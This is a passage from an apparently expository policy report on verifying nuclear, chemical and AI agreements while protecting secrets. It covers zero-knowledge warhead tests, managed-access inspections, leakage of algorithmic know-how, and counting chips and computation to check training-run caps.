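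The INMM paper explains the principle with marbles. Alice has two cups holding the same number of marbles, between 1 and 100, and wants to prove to Bob that the numbers are equal without revealing them. She prepares two buckets, each holding 100 marbles minus the secret number. Bob chooses which cup to pour into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. If Alice is honest, he finds 100 in both whatever the secret number is, so he learns nothing about it from the count. If her cups differ, she can prepare a bucket to suit each one, but Bob has a 50 per cent chance of pairing them wrongly and exposing her. If she cheats this way five times, the chance that he catches her is 1 − (1/2)^5, or about 97 per cent.

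With warheads, neutrons take the place of marbles. The detectors are small vials of gel that contain suspended droplets. When a fast neutron hits a droplet, it can turn into a visible bubble, which remains in the gel. The vials need no electronics, and nobody can tell a bubble from an earlier exposure from one made during the test. The test then goes as follows:

1. The two sides agree on a target total for every detector, usually the number of bubbles it would show if nothing stood between it and the neutron source. They also agree how far a result may stray from the target.
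2. The host, working alone, exposes each detector to enough neutrons to give it the "negative" of the reference warhead's image. Where the warhead lets many neutrons through, the host preloads few bubbles, and where it blocks many, the host preloads more.
3. The host brings out the reference warhead, the item under inspection and a preloaded set of detectors for each. The inspector chooses which set to use with which object.
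4. The host fires neutrons through each object at its detectors, and both sides measure the output of the source with their own instruments.
5. Both sides count the bubbles. If the objects match, every detector shows roughly the target total and the image is blank.
6. The inspector tests some of the detectors again to confirm that they were working.

Glaser (2015) used a target of 5,000 bubbles per detector in simulations. If the reference warhead would let through enough neutrons to add 3,200 bubbles to a detector, for example, the host preloads that detector with 1,800. An identical warhead also adds about 3,200, so the total comes to about 5,000. The inspector sees only the total and cannot tell how much of it was preloaded.

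Neutrons arrive at random, so the total varies. A count of this kind typically varies by the square root of its expected number, in this case about 71. The preload has to be random too. If the host always preloaded exactly 1,800 bubbles, repeated totals would vary only as much as the measurement does, by about 57, the square root of 3,200. An inspector could then square that number to recover the secret 3,200. A random preload varies by about 42, the square root of 1,800. Combined with the measurement's 57, this gives 71, the same variation as with nothing in the beam.

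Now suppose the host presents a dummy that lets through a little more and would add 3,500.

| Preload | Object in the beam | Bubbles added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800, made for the reference | Reference | 3,200 | 5,000 |
| 1,800, made for the reference | Dummy | 3,500 | 5,300 |
| 1,500, made for the dummy | Dummy | 3,500 | 5,000 |
| 1,500, made for the dummy | Reference | 3,200 | 4,700 |

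A total of 5,300 exceeds the target by more than four times the typical variation, so the dummy fails with an honest preload. It passes with a preload made to match it, but the host cannot know which object the inspector will pair with that preload.

Testing more objects at once lowers a cheating host's chance of escaping detection. Suppose there are ten objects: nine dummies with matching preloads and the real reference. The one genuine preload has a one-in-ten chance of going to the reference. If it goes elsewhere, suppose the test still misses the mismatch 10 per cent of the time. The host then escapes detection with a probability of at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent, and the inspector can ask for another round.

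### Aluminium, steel and the problem of the first warhead

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tried the method with real neutrons but no warhead or nuclear material. They stacked two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in a pattern, hid them under an aluminium hood, and placed seven bubble detectors behind them. They used neutrons of a single energy and viewed the pattern from one direction. They added up the counts from ten exposures of about four minutes each to reach a target of 1,191 bubbles per detector.

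When the hidden pattern matched the reference, the totals scattered around the target as the theory predicted and showed no trace of the cubes. Philippe and colleagues then tried four altered patterns. The test clearly detected a left-to-right swap, an extra steel cube and a missing steel cube. The result was less clear when they replaced one steel cube with aluminium. A matching pattern would produce a result that far off about 1.3 per cent of the time, so they recommended a stricter threshold or repeated tests for differences of that size.

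The experiment showed that the arithmetic works with real detectors, including ones that differ slightly in sensitivity. It is much weaker evidence of how the method would perform on a warhead, which has a more complicated shape and emits neutrons of its own. Counting more bubbles might reveal smaller substitutions, because random variation is about 3 per cent of a total of 1,191 but only 1.4 per cent of 5,000.

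A more basic difficulty is that the test shows only that objects are alike. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a 2015 review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, notes that all the objects a host presents could match and still be empty containers. Someone therefore has to establish that at least one is a warhead. Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013) calls this reference the "golden warhead". The usual suggestion is for inspectors to choose one from a deployed missile, since a state would take a considerable risk by arming its missiles with dummies. That is a good reason to trust the reference, but it depends on an assumption about military behaviour that the test does not confirm. Inspectors would also have to guard the chosen warhead between inspections, because this method needs the object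 itself each time.

The Sandia reviewers also found that the method protects the secret only when the test runs without errors. If the object is slightly misaligned, its edges show up in the image. If the neutron source fails to fire, the detectors show only the preload, which is the complete negative of the warhead. Smaller errors could add up over many inspections until an image emerged. The host has a strong reason not to cheat, because a failed test may expose part of the design, but an honest host could also lose secrets by accident.

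Cryptographers deal with chance errors by repeating a proof thousands of times on a computer. But each measurement on a warhead could take tens of minutes to hours, and the reviewers thought that many more than tens of measurements per object would be impractical. They were more enthusiastic about letting the inspector choose the pairings at the last minute, which could also strengthen inspections that use other kinds of detector.

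Physicists have since tried other ways to hide the image. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes an experiment in which neutrons pass through the object and then through a filter whose composition only the host knows. The inspector sees their combined effect. If the reference and the inspected object give the same combined signal from several angles, they match. The inspector can work out only an upper limit on how much material the object contains.

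No treaty has yet used an attribute test, a template test or a zero-knowledge test on a warhead. As of April 2026, Mayhew and colleagues described some of these systems as fairly mature but untried in this setting. They thought that negotiators' unfamiliarity with zero-knowledge methods could slow their adoption.

### Short visits to the centrifuge hall

Inspectors have more practical experience with secret industrial methods. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage at Western nuclear plants, according to a US State Department report cited in *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023). West Germany still accepted inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly to show Moscow that it was not building a bomb. Inspection agreements have continued to address industrial secrets. The preamble to one agreement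 with the IAEA, published by the UK government (2018), recalls the agency's duty to "take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets".

Gas centrifuges made this duty hard to fulfil. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A plant pipes thousands of them together in groups called cascades. With the declared piping, the plant makes fuel for power stations, but the same machines can make material for bombs if the operator changes the piping or runs the gas through repeatedly. The machines' design is a valuable trade secret and would help any country that wants a weapons programme, so operators did not want inspectors wandering among them.

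Much of the checking can take place outside the cascade hall. Inspectors weigh the cylinders of gas that enter and leave the plant and measure how enriched the uranium is. But these measurements would not reveal uranium that the operator fed in secretly, so inspectors also needed to look inside the hall.

Between 1980 and 1983, six countries with an interest in centrifuges worked out a compromise with the inspectorates in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, called limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors could ask to enter a cascade hall without warning, typically between four and twelve times a year at a plant of moderate size, and the operator had to let them in within two hours. That gave the operator time to cover sensitive equipment but not to undo major changes to the piping. Escorts led the inspectors along an agreed route, where the inspectors could compare the visible pipes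 with the declared layout and take radiation readings.

Inspectors did not need to see inside a centrifuge, because a forbidden change would affect the connections between centrifuges or the uranium they produced. From the 1990s, inspectors also wiped surfaces for dust, since a few particles of highly enriched uranium can reveal what a plant has produced without showing how its rotors work.

The best-known theft of centrifuge designs was by Abdul Qadeer Khan, who took them to Pakistan in the 1970s after working for a Dutch contractor, not as an inspector. This doesn't prove that inspections leaked nothing, but an insider had better access than an inspector on a fixed route.

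### Chemical tests with most of the answer hidden

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, reaches much further into ordinary industry. Some chemicals used in pesticides, plastics or ink can also be used to make poison gas. Vaynman and Volpe report that companies pressed for limits on inspections during the negotiations because they wanted to protect their trade secrets.

The convention allows managed access, especially during challenge inspections, which a member can request at a site it suspects. The hosts may remove confidential papers, cover equipment, log off computers and ask inspectors to pick a few rooms at random instead of entering them all. If they refuse access to something, they must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in another way. Up to 2025 no state had requested a challenge inspection, so the most demanding form of managed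 access had never been tested in a real case. Mayhew and colleagues note that a plant generally receives no more than three routine inspections in ten years, to limit cost and disruption.

Chemical analysis raises the same problem as a radiation reading, because a full analysis could reveal a company's recipe. The inspectors' usual instrument separates a sample into its components, breaks up their molecules and records the masses of the fragments, which form a pattern that identifies each substance. In "blinded" mode, the software compares these patterns with a library of chemicals relevant to the convention and displays only the matches. An inspector can learn that a sample contains a nerve agent or one of its breakdown products without learning what else the factory makes.

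This works as an information barrier for chemistry, and it has a similar weakness to an attribute test because the instrument finds only chemicals in its library. The Novichok nerve agents, one of which poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, did not appear on the convention's lists until 2020.

### Why biology had no equivalent

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and production of biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. From 1995, its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. In July 2001, the United States rejected the draft and the talks collapsed.

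American officials argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat but would put confidential business information and biodefence work at risk. Those two risks are practical examples of Coe and Vaynman's security condition. But an essay in War on the Rocks attributes the failure partly to ordinary politics, and also lists a dispute over export controls among the causes. Better protection for trade secrets would not have settled that dispute, because some developing countries wanted easier access to biological equipment while Western governments wanted to keep their controls.

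A blinded test would also have been hard to devise. A nerve agent has almost no legitimate place in a pesticide factory, so finding one is strong evidence of a violation. But a dangerous microbe may be in a laboratory because scientists are making a vaccine against it. The same essay points out that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An inspector would have to understand the purpose of the work, which could mean reading research plans and questioning staff. Microbes also multiply, so a small sample that someone hides or destroys could matter as much as a large stock.

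Vaynman and Volpe explain such differences by two features of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on the technology's physical appearance, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armies and industries use the technology. Both affect Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because uses that look alike call for closer inspection, and inspecting a widely used technology exposes more unrelated secrets to inspectors.

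| Technology | Can observers tell military from civilian use? | How widely is it used? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles from 1970 | Yes | Narrowly | Limits, at first checked by satellites |
| Warships between the world wars | Yes | Widely | Limits without inspectors |
| Nuclear material production | No | Narrowly | Intrusive inspections |
| Chemicals | No | Narrowly by armies, widely by industry | Inspections with protection for trade secrets |
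| Biotechnology since 1953 | No | Widely | A ban without routine inspections |

They tested the idea on 24 weapon technologies and found that limits almost never emerged in what they call the "dead zone", where civilian and military uses looked alike and the technology was widespread. In talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, for example, the Soviet Union wanted to count the US Space Shuttle as such a weapon, because a spacecraft that can meet a satellite to repair it could also damage it. The Reagan administration later concluded that close inspection of space systems would disclose too much, and no ban followed.

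Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone too. They expect any sign of military use to be hidden in a system's code, which states would not let rivals inspect. They suggest that agreements should govern how states use AI instead of what they possess.

This is a strong argument against trying to separate military from civilian models. It is weaker against compute caps, which would limit large training runs whatever their purpose, so an inspector might never have to determine whether a model was military. The study also excludes components such as microprocessors because they are not weapons in themselves. Vaynman and Volpe say that most of the excluded technologies would have counted as both widespread and hard to distinguish, but states had made little attempt to limit them, so the historical record cannot show whether such limits would have failed.

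### What the inspectors and hosts had to agree on

The methods that protected secrets all depended on narrow questions, such as whether two warheads matched, whether a cascade's piping had changed, or whether a sample contained a listed chemical. A yes-or-no question leaves less room for spying, but it also leaves some things unchecked, such as a poison that isn't on the list. The biological weapons negotiators had to ask about purpose, and no instrument could answer that with a yes or no.

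Inspectors also needed a reference that both sides had agreed on before the inspection. For chemicals, it was the library of known patterns, and for centrifuges, the declared layout of the plant. A warhead test would need the golden warhead, one accepted as genuine. If the reference were false, every later match would be worthless.

Neither side could have sole control of the equipment. Chemical inspectors bring approved instruments, which the hosts may examine first. In the zero-knowledge test, the host prepares the detectors and the inspector decides where to use them. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* proposes that the inspector make the detectors instead. Before handing them over, she would shine a laser through each one from several angles and record the pattern of scattered light, which depends on the arrangement of droplets inside and is extremely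 hard to copy. She could use these patterns to recognise her detectors later. The host could take apart a random selection to look for hidden devices.

An AI agreement might meet these conditions if it limited the amount of computation used in a training run, since an engineer can compare the measured amount with the limit. An agreement about new training methods would be harder to verify this way, because inspectors would have no reference for a method that nobody outside the laboratory has seen.

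## How easily does algorithmic know-how leak, and how far can it be copied?

An inspector who saw a laboratory's unpublished training method could remember it and describe it after returning to their own country. The damage would depend on how much of the method the inspector could remember, and on whether a rival's engineers could make it work from a description.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, examines how algorithmic know-how leaks and what it would take to protect it. It focuses on spies, hackers and careless employees rather than treaty inspectors. Much of its analysis still applies, because an inspector from a rival state would have some of the same opportunities as a spy, with official permission to be on site.

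### What counts as an insight

Their unit of algorithmic know-how is the "algorithmic insight", a new technique, method or piece of design knowledge that makes AI systems substantially more efficient, more capable or easier to deploy. The term excludes weights, raw data and textbook knowledge.

Many insights concern training. The best known is the transformer, an architecture that processes the words of a passage in parallel instead of one after another, which suits modern chips. Other insights improve a model after its main training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and further training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Others apply to finished models. For example, storing a model's numbers less precisely makes it cheaper to run, and prompting it to reason step by step can improve its answers.

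Experts in the discussions behind the study also counted knowledge of what does not work as know-how. A failed experiment can use as much computation as a successful one, and a rival who hears about the failure can skip the experiment.

An insight usually exists in several places. A training recipe may be in source code, design documents, chat messages, slides for managers and the memories of the people who use it. A model's weights also hold traces of the methods that produced them. Outsiders can sometimes infer part of an architecture from a model's answers and response times, though a subtle training trick may leave no outward sign. Researchers have used ordinary paid access to extract one component of OpenAI's models, the table that turns pieces of text into numbers.

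### Two terabytes and thirty kilobytes

The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at two bytes each, fill 2 terabytes. A 30-kilobyte memo, about 5,000 words of plain text, can describe a training method. The weights are about 67 million times larger than the memo.

| Item | Size | Time to copy at 100 megabits a second | Could an inspector memorise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 2 terabytes | About 44 hours | No |
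| 50,000 lines of training code, 40 characters each | 2 megabytes | 0.16 seconds | No |
| Memo describing a method | 30 kilobytes | 0.002 seconds | The main points, after one reading |

Inspectors under New START could not use their own phones at a missile base. A similar rule in a data centre would protect the weights and most of the code, as long as the hosts also searched for storage devices and watched the network, but it would not protect the memo.

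Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an algorithmic insight is and how complicated it is, so the most valuable insights are not necessarily harder to leak. Experts at their workshop pointed out that the central idea of the transformer, one of the most important in the field, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

Companies can keep weights in one place. The second of five security levels in an earlier RAND framework for protecting weights calls for storing them only on servers, never on laptops. Companies can't confine a method this way, because the researchers who apply it have to know it.

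A thief who steals a model's weights can run that model straight away, whereas one who learns the method behind it has nothing to run but can use the method to train many models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rival that had learned the technique before its publication could have made every later language model it trained more useful, but only if it had enough chips, data and skilled engineers to train such models.

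### What it would take to keep a method secret

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal or leak an insight. Six were not on the earlier list for weights, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder and elicitation, the intelligence technique of drawing out secrets in apparently innocent conversation. Neither requires equipment, and an inspector would have a legitimate reason to stand near screens and ask questions.

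They then describe five cumulative levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Standard security software and intrusion alarms |
| 2 | A professional hacker with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Staff training; sensitive research goes only to teams that need it |
| 3 | A criminal group with up to $1 million, or a disgruntled employee | Formal secrecy labels, separate compartments, no personal devices |
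| 4 | A routine operation by a leading state, with about 100 people and up to $10 million | Disconnected networks, shielded rooms, strict rules on foreign travel |
| 5 | A top-priority state operation, with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion | Isolated buildings, government-style vetting, no remote work, living quarters on site |

Compartments are the main protection from level 3 upwards, and an invented example in the study shows how they work. Dr Chen, who chooses training data, needs to know how a secret training recipe performs with different mixes of data. In a company with no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 3, someone with access to the recipe writes her a summary of how the data affects the recipe's efficiency, leaving out the techniques. At level 5, she does not know who works on the recipe. Two researchers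 write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and she receives it on a physical storage device.

Like Dr Chen, an inspector would need one fact about a recipe, not the recipe itself. But Dr Chen can believe the summary because her colleagues have no reason to deceive her, whereas an inspector is there because the hosts might have a reason to.

Level 5 is also hard to combine with more than superficial inspections, because a laboratory that keeps its own researchers out of one another's buildings will not readily admit a foreign official. Compartments would at least limit how much the official could learn in one visit. But the buildings and staff vetting take years to arrange, so a state that expected to accept inspectors would have to start well before signing an agreement.

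These findings rest largely on the judgment of 20 experts who took part in or contributed to a workshop in May 2025. Most worked in security, and only one was listed as an expert in AI research. They were well placed to judge how secrets leak, but not necessarily whether a rival could use a leaked method. The study also does not estimate the damage from any particular theft.

### How rivals catch up without an inspection

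Rivals can copy a good deal without stealing anything, because some methods are public and outsiders can rebuild them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) followed published practice to train small models with a pre-2017 architecture, an early transformer design and a modern one. Their work shows that a university team can reproduce published methods on a small scale. It is weaker evidence about leaks, because researchers write papers partly so that others can follow them, whereas an inspector would leave with an incomplete memory of someone else's notes.

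The Chinese company DeepSeek caught up on a much larger scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite public reports that its V3 and R1 models rivalled leading American ones on several benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the computation and budget, which they attribute at least partly to better algorithms. DeepSeek put the computing cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, excluding all the earlier research and trial runs. Outside analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. A stolen recipe could have saved DeepSeek some of the trial runs, but the company would still have needed the hardware.

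Some developers, such as DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, while others keep theirs private. The time these open-weight models take to match closed ones is only a rough measure of how quickly know-how spreads. A short lag shows that secrecy has not held rivals back for long, but it doesn't show how they caught up. They may have found the methods themselves, read about them, hired people who knew them or bought more chips. The lag also starts at the closed model's release, and by then its developer may have been using the new method privately for months.

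Distillation makes the lag still harder to interpret. A developer distils a model by training another one on its answers, so that the second model learns much of what the first can do. A rival can close a gap in capability this way without learning how the original model's developer chose its data or kept its training run stable, and so may still not know how to make the next advance. Equal performance is therefore poor evidence that two developers have the same know-how.

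Even knowing that something is possible can help others reproduce it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as an idea that outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer. Sytsma (2026) argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that once a developer has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware improves and knowledge spreads.

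The security condition in Coe and Vaynman's model counts only what inspection adds to a rival's strength. If the rival could get the same capability by distillation, or would have read about the method within a few months anyway, the host loses less than the secret's full value by allowing the inspection. The host is most exposed when inspectors could learn methods that nobody can infer from outside and nobody else is close to finding.

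### The bomb that Fuchs described

Nuclear weapons are a harder test of copying, because the Soviet Union obtained a design that its owners were trying to keep secret. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, had worked since 1944 with the British delegation at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). In June 1945 he drove to Santa Fe and gave a courier a package for Soviet intelligence. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) reports that it contained a description and a detailed diagram of the type of bomb that the United States would soon test in New Mexico and drop on Nagasaki.

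According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the first Soviet bomb, which exploded in 1949, was an exact copy of the American one, built with the help of detailed design information from Soviet intelligence. This suggests that a weapon can be copied from a good enough description. But the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original project, according to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in the CIA's journal in 2013. Soviet engineers had to build an entire nuclear industry and work out for themselves many procedures that the Americans had learned by practice.

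MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that such practical skill, which they call tacit knowledge, is crucial to weapons design. In their definitions, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols and pass on in a document, while tacit knowledge has not been written down and perhaps cannot be. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if all the designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to do some reinventing as well as copying.

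Even the founders of the American project underestimated how hard it would be to design the bomb. According to an article in The Independent, Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought the design work would be too easy. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people.

Dennis gives other examples. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed. One explosion was too weak to knock down the tower that held the device. Pakistan reportedly received a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons from China in 1982, but this seems to have done little to speed up its programme. Training an excellent astrophysicist to design weapons took about ten years, and even at the height of the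 Cold War the United States had only about 50 designers at that level.

These cases vary in strength. Livermore's designers were trying new materials and techniques, so their failures show how hard it is to innovate more than how hard it is to copy. The account of Pakistan depends on news reports, as Dennis acknowledges. The four Soviet years do not show how much time Fuchs saved, because nobody knows how long the work would have taken without him. Dennis concludes only that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a programme.

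The delay would probably be shorter in AI, at least between the United States and China. Much of the Soviet effort went into building plants to make plutonium and enriched uranium. The nearest equivalent in AI is a supply of chips and data centres, which both countries already have in large numbers. Both also have engineers who have trained advanced models. Tacit knowledge therefore protects each country better against a small state or a criminal group than against the other country, the rival with which a major AI treaty would matter most.

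Tacit knowledge also becomes easier to obtain with time. Dennis describes how the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, at first worked only for technicians with "golden hands", until manufacturers built the skill into machines that any laboratory could buy. Some AI engineering skill has similarly been built into open-source software that most developers now use. The newest methods have no such tools yet, so an inspector's notes would be least adequate for copying them.

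### Gains that appear only at scale

Some methods are worth much more to a state that can train large models. By one estimate, language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues later investigated which changes accounted for this gain. They replaced one component at a time in small modern models with an older version and measured how much more computation the models then needed to reach the same performance.

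Most of the changes tested improved efficiency less than twofold. Together, the changes made the small models 7.9 times as efficient as the older design, well short of the 21.7 times that multiplying the separate gains would give. A company that stole several tricks might likewise find that their gains overlapped.

The gain from switching to the transformer, by contrast, grew with the amount of computation used. The older design, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance. It needed 29 times as much to reach a better level, which took more computation with either design. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the trend and estimated a gap of about 77 times for the larger models of 2017.

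Their second example is a rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training data. In 2020 researchers recommended putting most of it into a larger model. Two years later another group found that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. The new rule helps more as training runs get larger.

By extrapolating, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. The move from the LSTM to the transformer contributed a factor of 352 and the new rule a factor of 3.7. Together these multiply to about 1,300, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 for everything else they counted.

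The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, far fewer than a leading model, so the figures for large runs depend on the trend continuing well beyond the range the researchers measured. The researchers also had to assume that developers followed the 2020 recommendation until it was corrected. The evidence that some gains grow with scale is stronger than the evidence for any of the large multipliers.

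*GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, gives a similar warning. Effective compute treats better algorithms as a single multiplier, but their benefit may differ between small and large training runs. Algorithmic progress may also reduce the cost of existing capabilities faster than it creates new ones. A leaked method that halves the cost of building today's models may therefore not help a rival build more capable ones.

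These results suggest that a thief with few chips would gain little from the methods that matter most. This gives the United States and China little protection from each other, because both have many chips. A cap on the size of training runs might help more, because neither country could then use a stolen method at the scale where it brings the largest gains.

The two largest gains also came from ideas that are easy to pass on. The rule for dividing computation can be stated in one sentence: increase the model and the data in equal proportion. Finding out that it was true was expensive, and the earlier researchers got it wrong partly because they had experimented on models that were too small. If an inspector learned only which of several known methods had worked in a very large run, telling a rival could save it the cost of testing the others.

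### What lasting exposure would cost

Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out knowledge, such as a training method, that state A can keep using after it stops inspecting state B. Neither they nor Brass-Gershovich and colleagues calculate how much harm this continued use would do, so the extension below is not theirs, and its numbers are only illustrative.

Suppose an inspection teaches A a method that is worth L to it in the first period. In each later period the method keeps a share r of its previous value. As before, a state gives the next period 0.9 times the weight of the present one. The total value is then

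L + (0.9r)L + (0.9r)²L + ... = L/(1 − 0.9r)

The total is 10L if the method never loses value (r = 1), about 2.7L if it keeps 70 per cent of its value each period, and about 1.8L if it keeps half.

In the earlier worked example, where the disputed stake was worth 1 per period, a deal could survive only if inspections added no more than 0.91 to A's expected payoff from a conflict. This limits L to about 0.09, or 9 per cent of one period's stake, for a method that never ages. The limit rises to about 0.34 for a method that keeps 70 per cent of its value each period, and to 0.50 for one that keeps half. Whether a deal could survive the same ten minutes in front of a screen therefore depends on how long the method stays useful.

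A method can lose its value because someone invents a better one, or because A would have found it or read about it anyway. If A has a 30 per cent chance in each period of learning the method by other means, and nothing else reduces its value, r is 0.7. Knowledge of bomb design seems to have lost value much more slowly. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, Yuli Khariton, a leader of the Soviet programme, thought decades after the first Soviet test that a document which had helped his colleagues copy the American bomb was still too detailed to publish.

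Some methods might become more valuable for a time, if A's engineers used them to discover others. If their value grew by 5 per cent a period, the total would be about 18L. If it grew by more than about 11 per cent a period forever, the total would be infinite, but in practice other researchers would eventually catch up.

If a method loses value over time, B can reduce its loss by waiting to show the method to inspectors. The next table gives the method's value to A, as seen from today, if it loses value at the same rate while it is still secret.

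| Share of value kept each period | Shown now | Shown after two periods | Shown after four periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 10L | 8.1L | 6.6L |
| 70 per cent | 2.7L | 1.1L | 0.4L |
| 50 per cent | 1.8L | 0.4L | 0.07L |

Waiting four periods cuts the loss by about a third if the method never loses value, but by about 84 per cent if it keeps only 70 per cent of its value each period. In the second case A still learns the method, but usually after finding something as good.

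Delaying disclosure also delays detection. In the earlier example, a secret attempt to arm had a 10 per cent chance of success in each period. If inspectors could see the relevant records only after two periods, B would have a 19 per cent chance of succeeding before they looked. With a four-period delay, the chance would be 34 per cent. B could safely open old training notes on this schedule, but A would need a faster way to tell whether a forbidden run was under way.

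## How much of an AI cap can be checked by counting chips and computation?

Inspecting hardware could give that faster warning. A forbidden training run uses thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and an inspector can look for both while the run is under way, without reading anyone's training notes. The inspector can also count the chips to work out the most computation a state could have performed. But two states can get very different results from the same amount of computation, so a limit that inspectors can measure well may still fail to limit what a state's AI can do.

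### A ceiling from four numbers

The basic calculation is a multiplication:

computation = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the largest number of operations a chip can perform each second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip reaches in use, which is below 100% because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data.

If 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, ran at peak speed for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), they would perform about 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, the total is 3.1 × 10^26. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives 40 per cent as an example of typical training utilisation.

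An inspector can count the chips, look up their speed and check how much time has passed, but utilisation is harder to verify because it depends on how well engineers keep the chips busy, which is part of the know-how a state wants to hide. The inspector can instead assume 100 per cent utilisation. That gives a ceiling no engineering can exceed, although it is 2.5 times too high for a state that manages 40 per cent. The treaty would also have to specify how precisely the chips store numbers, because many of them run about twice as fast at lower precision.

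The same formula shows how many chips a forbidden run would need. Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP, about ten times what the most powerful models of 2024 used. A developer would need about 32,000 chips to reach the cap in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. With 5,000 chips, the same run would take about 19 months. Inspectors can therefore use a chip census to rule out violations by small owners, provided those owners cannot pool their chips and have little time.

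### The case for compute

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives five reasons to verify AI through compute. Advanced AI needs enormous amounts of compute. Compute is detectable, because it takes up large buildings full of machines. It is excludable, meaning one party can keep it from another, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. It is quantifiable, in units such as operations per second. Its production is concentrated, since one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips.

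The last reason may be the strongest for now, because inspectors can watch a few factories much more easily than thousands of software teams. The first is more fragile because, although advanced AI needs a great deal of compute at any given time, the amount needed for a particular capability keeps falling.

The board proposes a reporting system that would use this concentration. Developers would notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and companies that rent out computing power would check for the notification before granting access. The board acknowledges that a developer could avoid hardware checks by renting computers in another country. It also found no consensus on whether rival states could rely on verification devices built into the hardware. Experts' estimates of what this would take ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total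 impossibility.

Many simpler methods already exist. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten, grouped by how much cooperation they require. Some need none, some need access to sites, and others need new rules for how manufacturers build chips. The table lists the methods most relevant to counting chips and computation, with ways to evade them taken from the paper.

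| Method | What it can establish | How a state might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and heat images | That a large data centre or chip factory exists | Build underground; pump the heat into a lake |
| Energy monitoring | Roughly how much computation a site could do | Put the data centre inside a power plant |
| Customs records | How many chips a country has imported | Make chips at home; use older ones |
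| Data centre inspections | The number, type and identity of the chips | Hide hardware; falsify logs |
| Chip factory inspections | An upper limit on how many chips a factory can make | Hide production lines |
| Location tracking on chips | Whether a chip is where its owner declared | Alter the chip; fake its location |

### Finding the chips

To count chips, Scher and Thiergart suggest that each country declare its AI data centres and keep a register of the chips in them. Inspectors would visit and check a random sample of the chips by their unique identifiers. Cameras and guarded exits would stop anyone from secretly moving chips out between visits. None of this needs new technology, so inspections could start within a year, though that would take strong political will.

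Inspectors can keep visits manageable by checking a random sample of chips. Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. An inspector who picks 300 entries from the register at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip missing (1 − 0.99^300).

Sampling the register will not reveal chips that a state never declared. To find those, inspectors have to compare the number of chips made at the factories with the number declared. They may be able to estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, but millions of chips were already in use by 2024, and no central authority had tracked them.

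Even a small gap in the global count could matter. If the factories had made three million chips and inspectors could locate 97 per cent of them, the missing 90,000 could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

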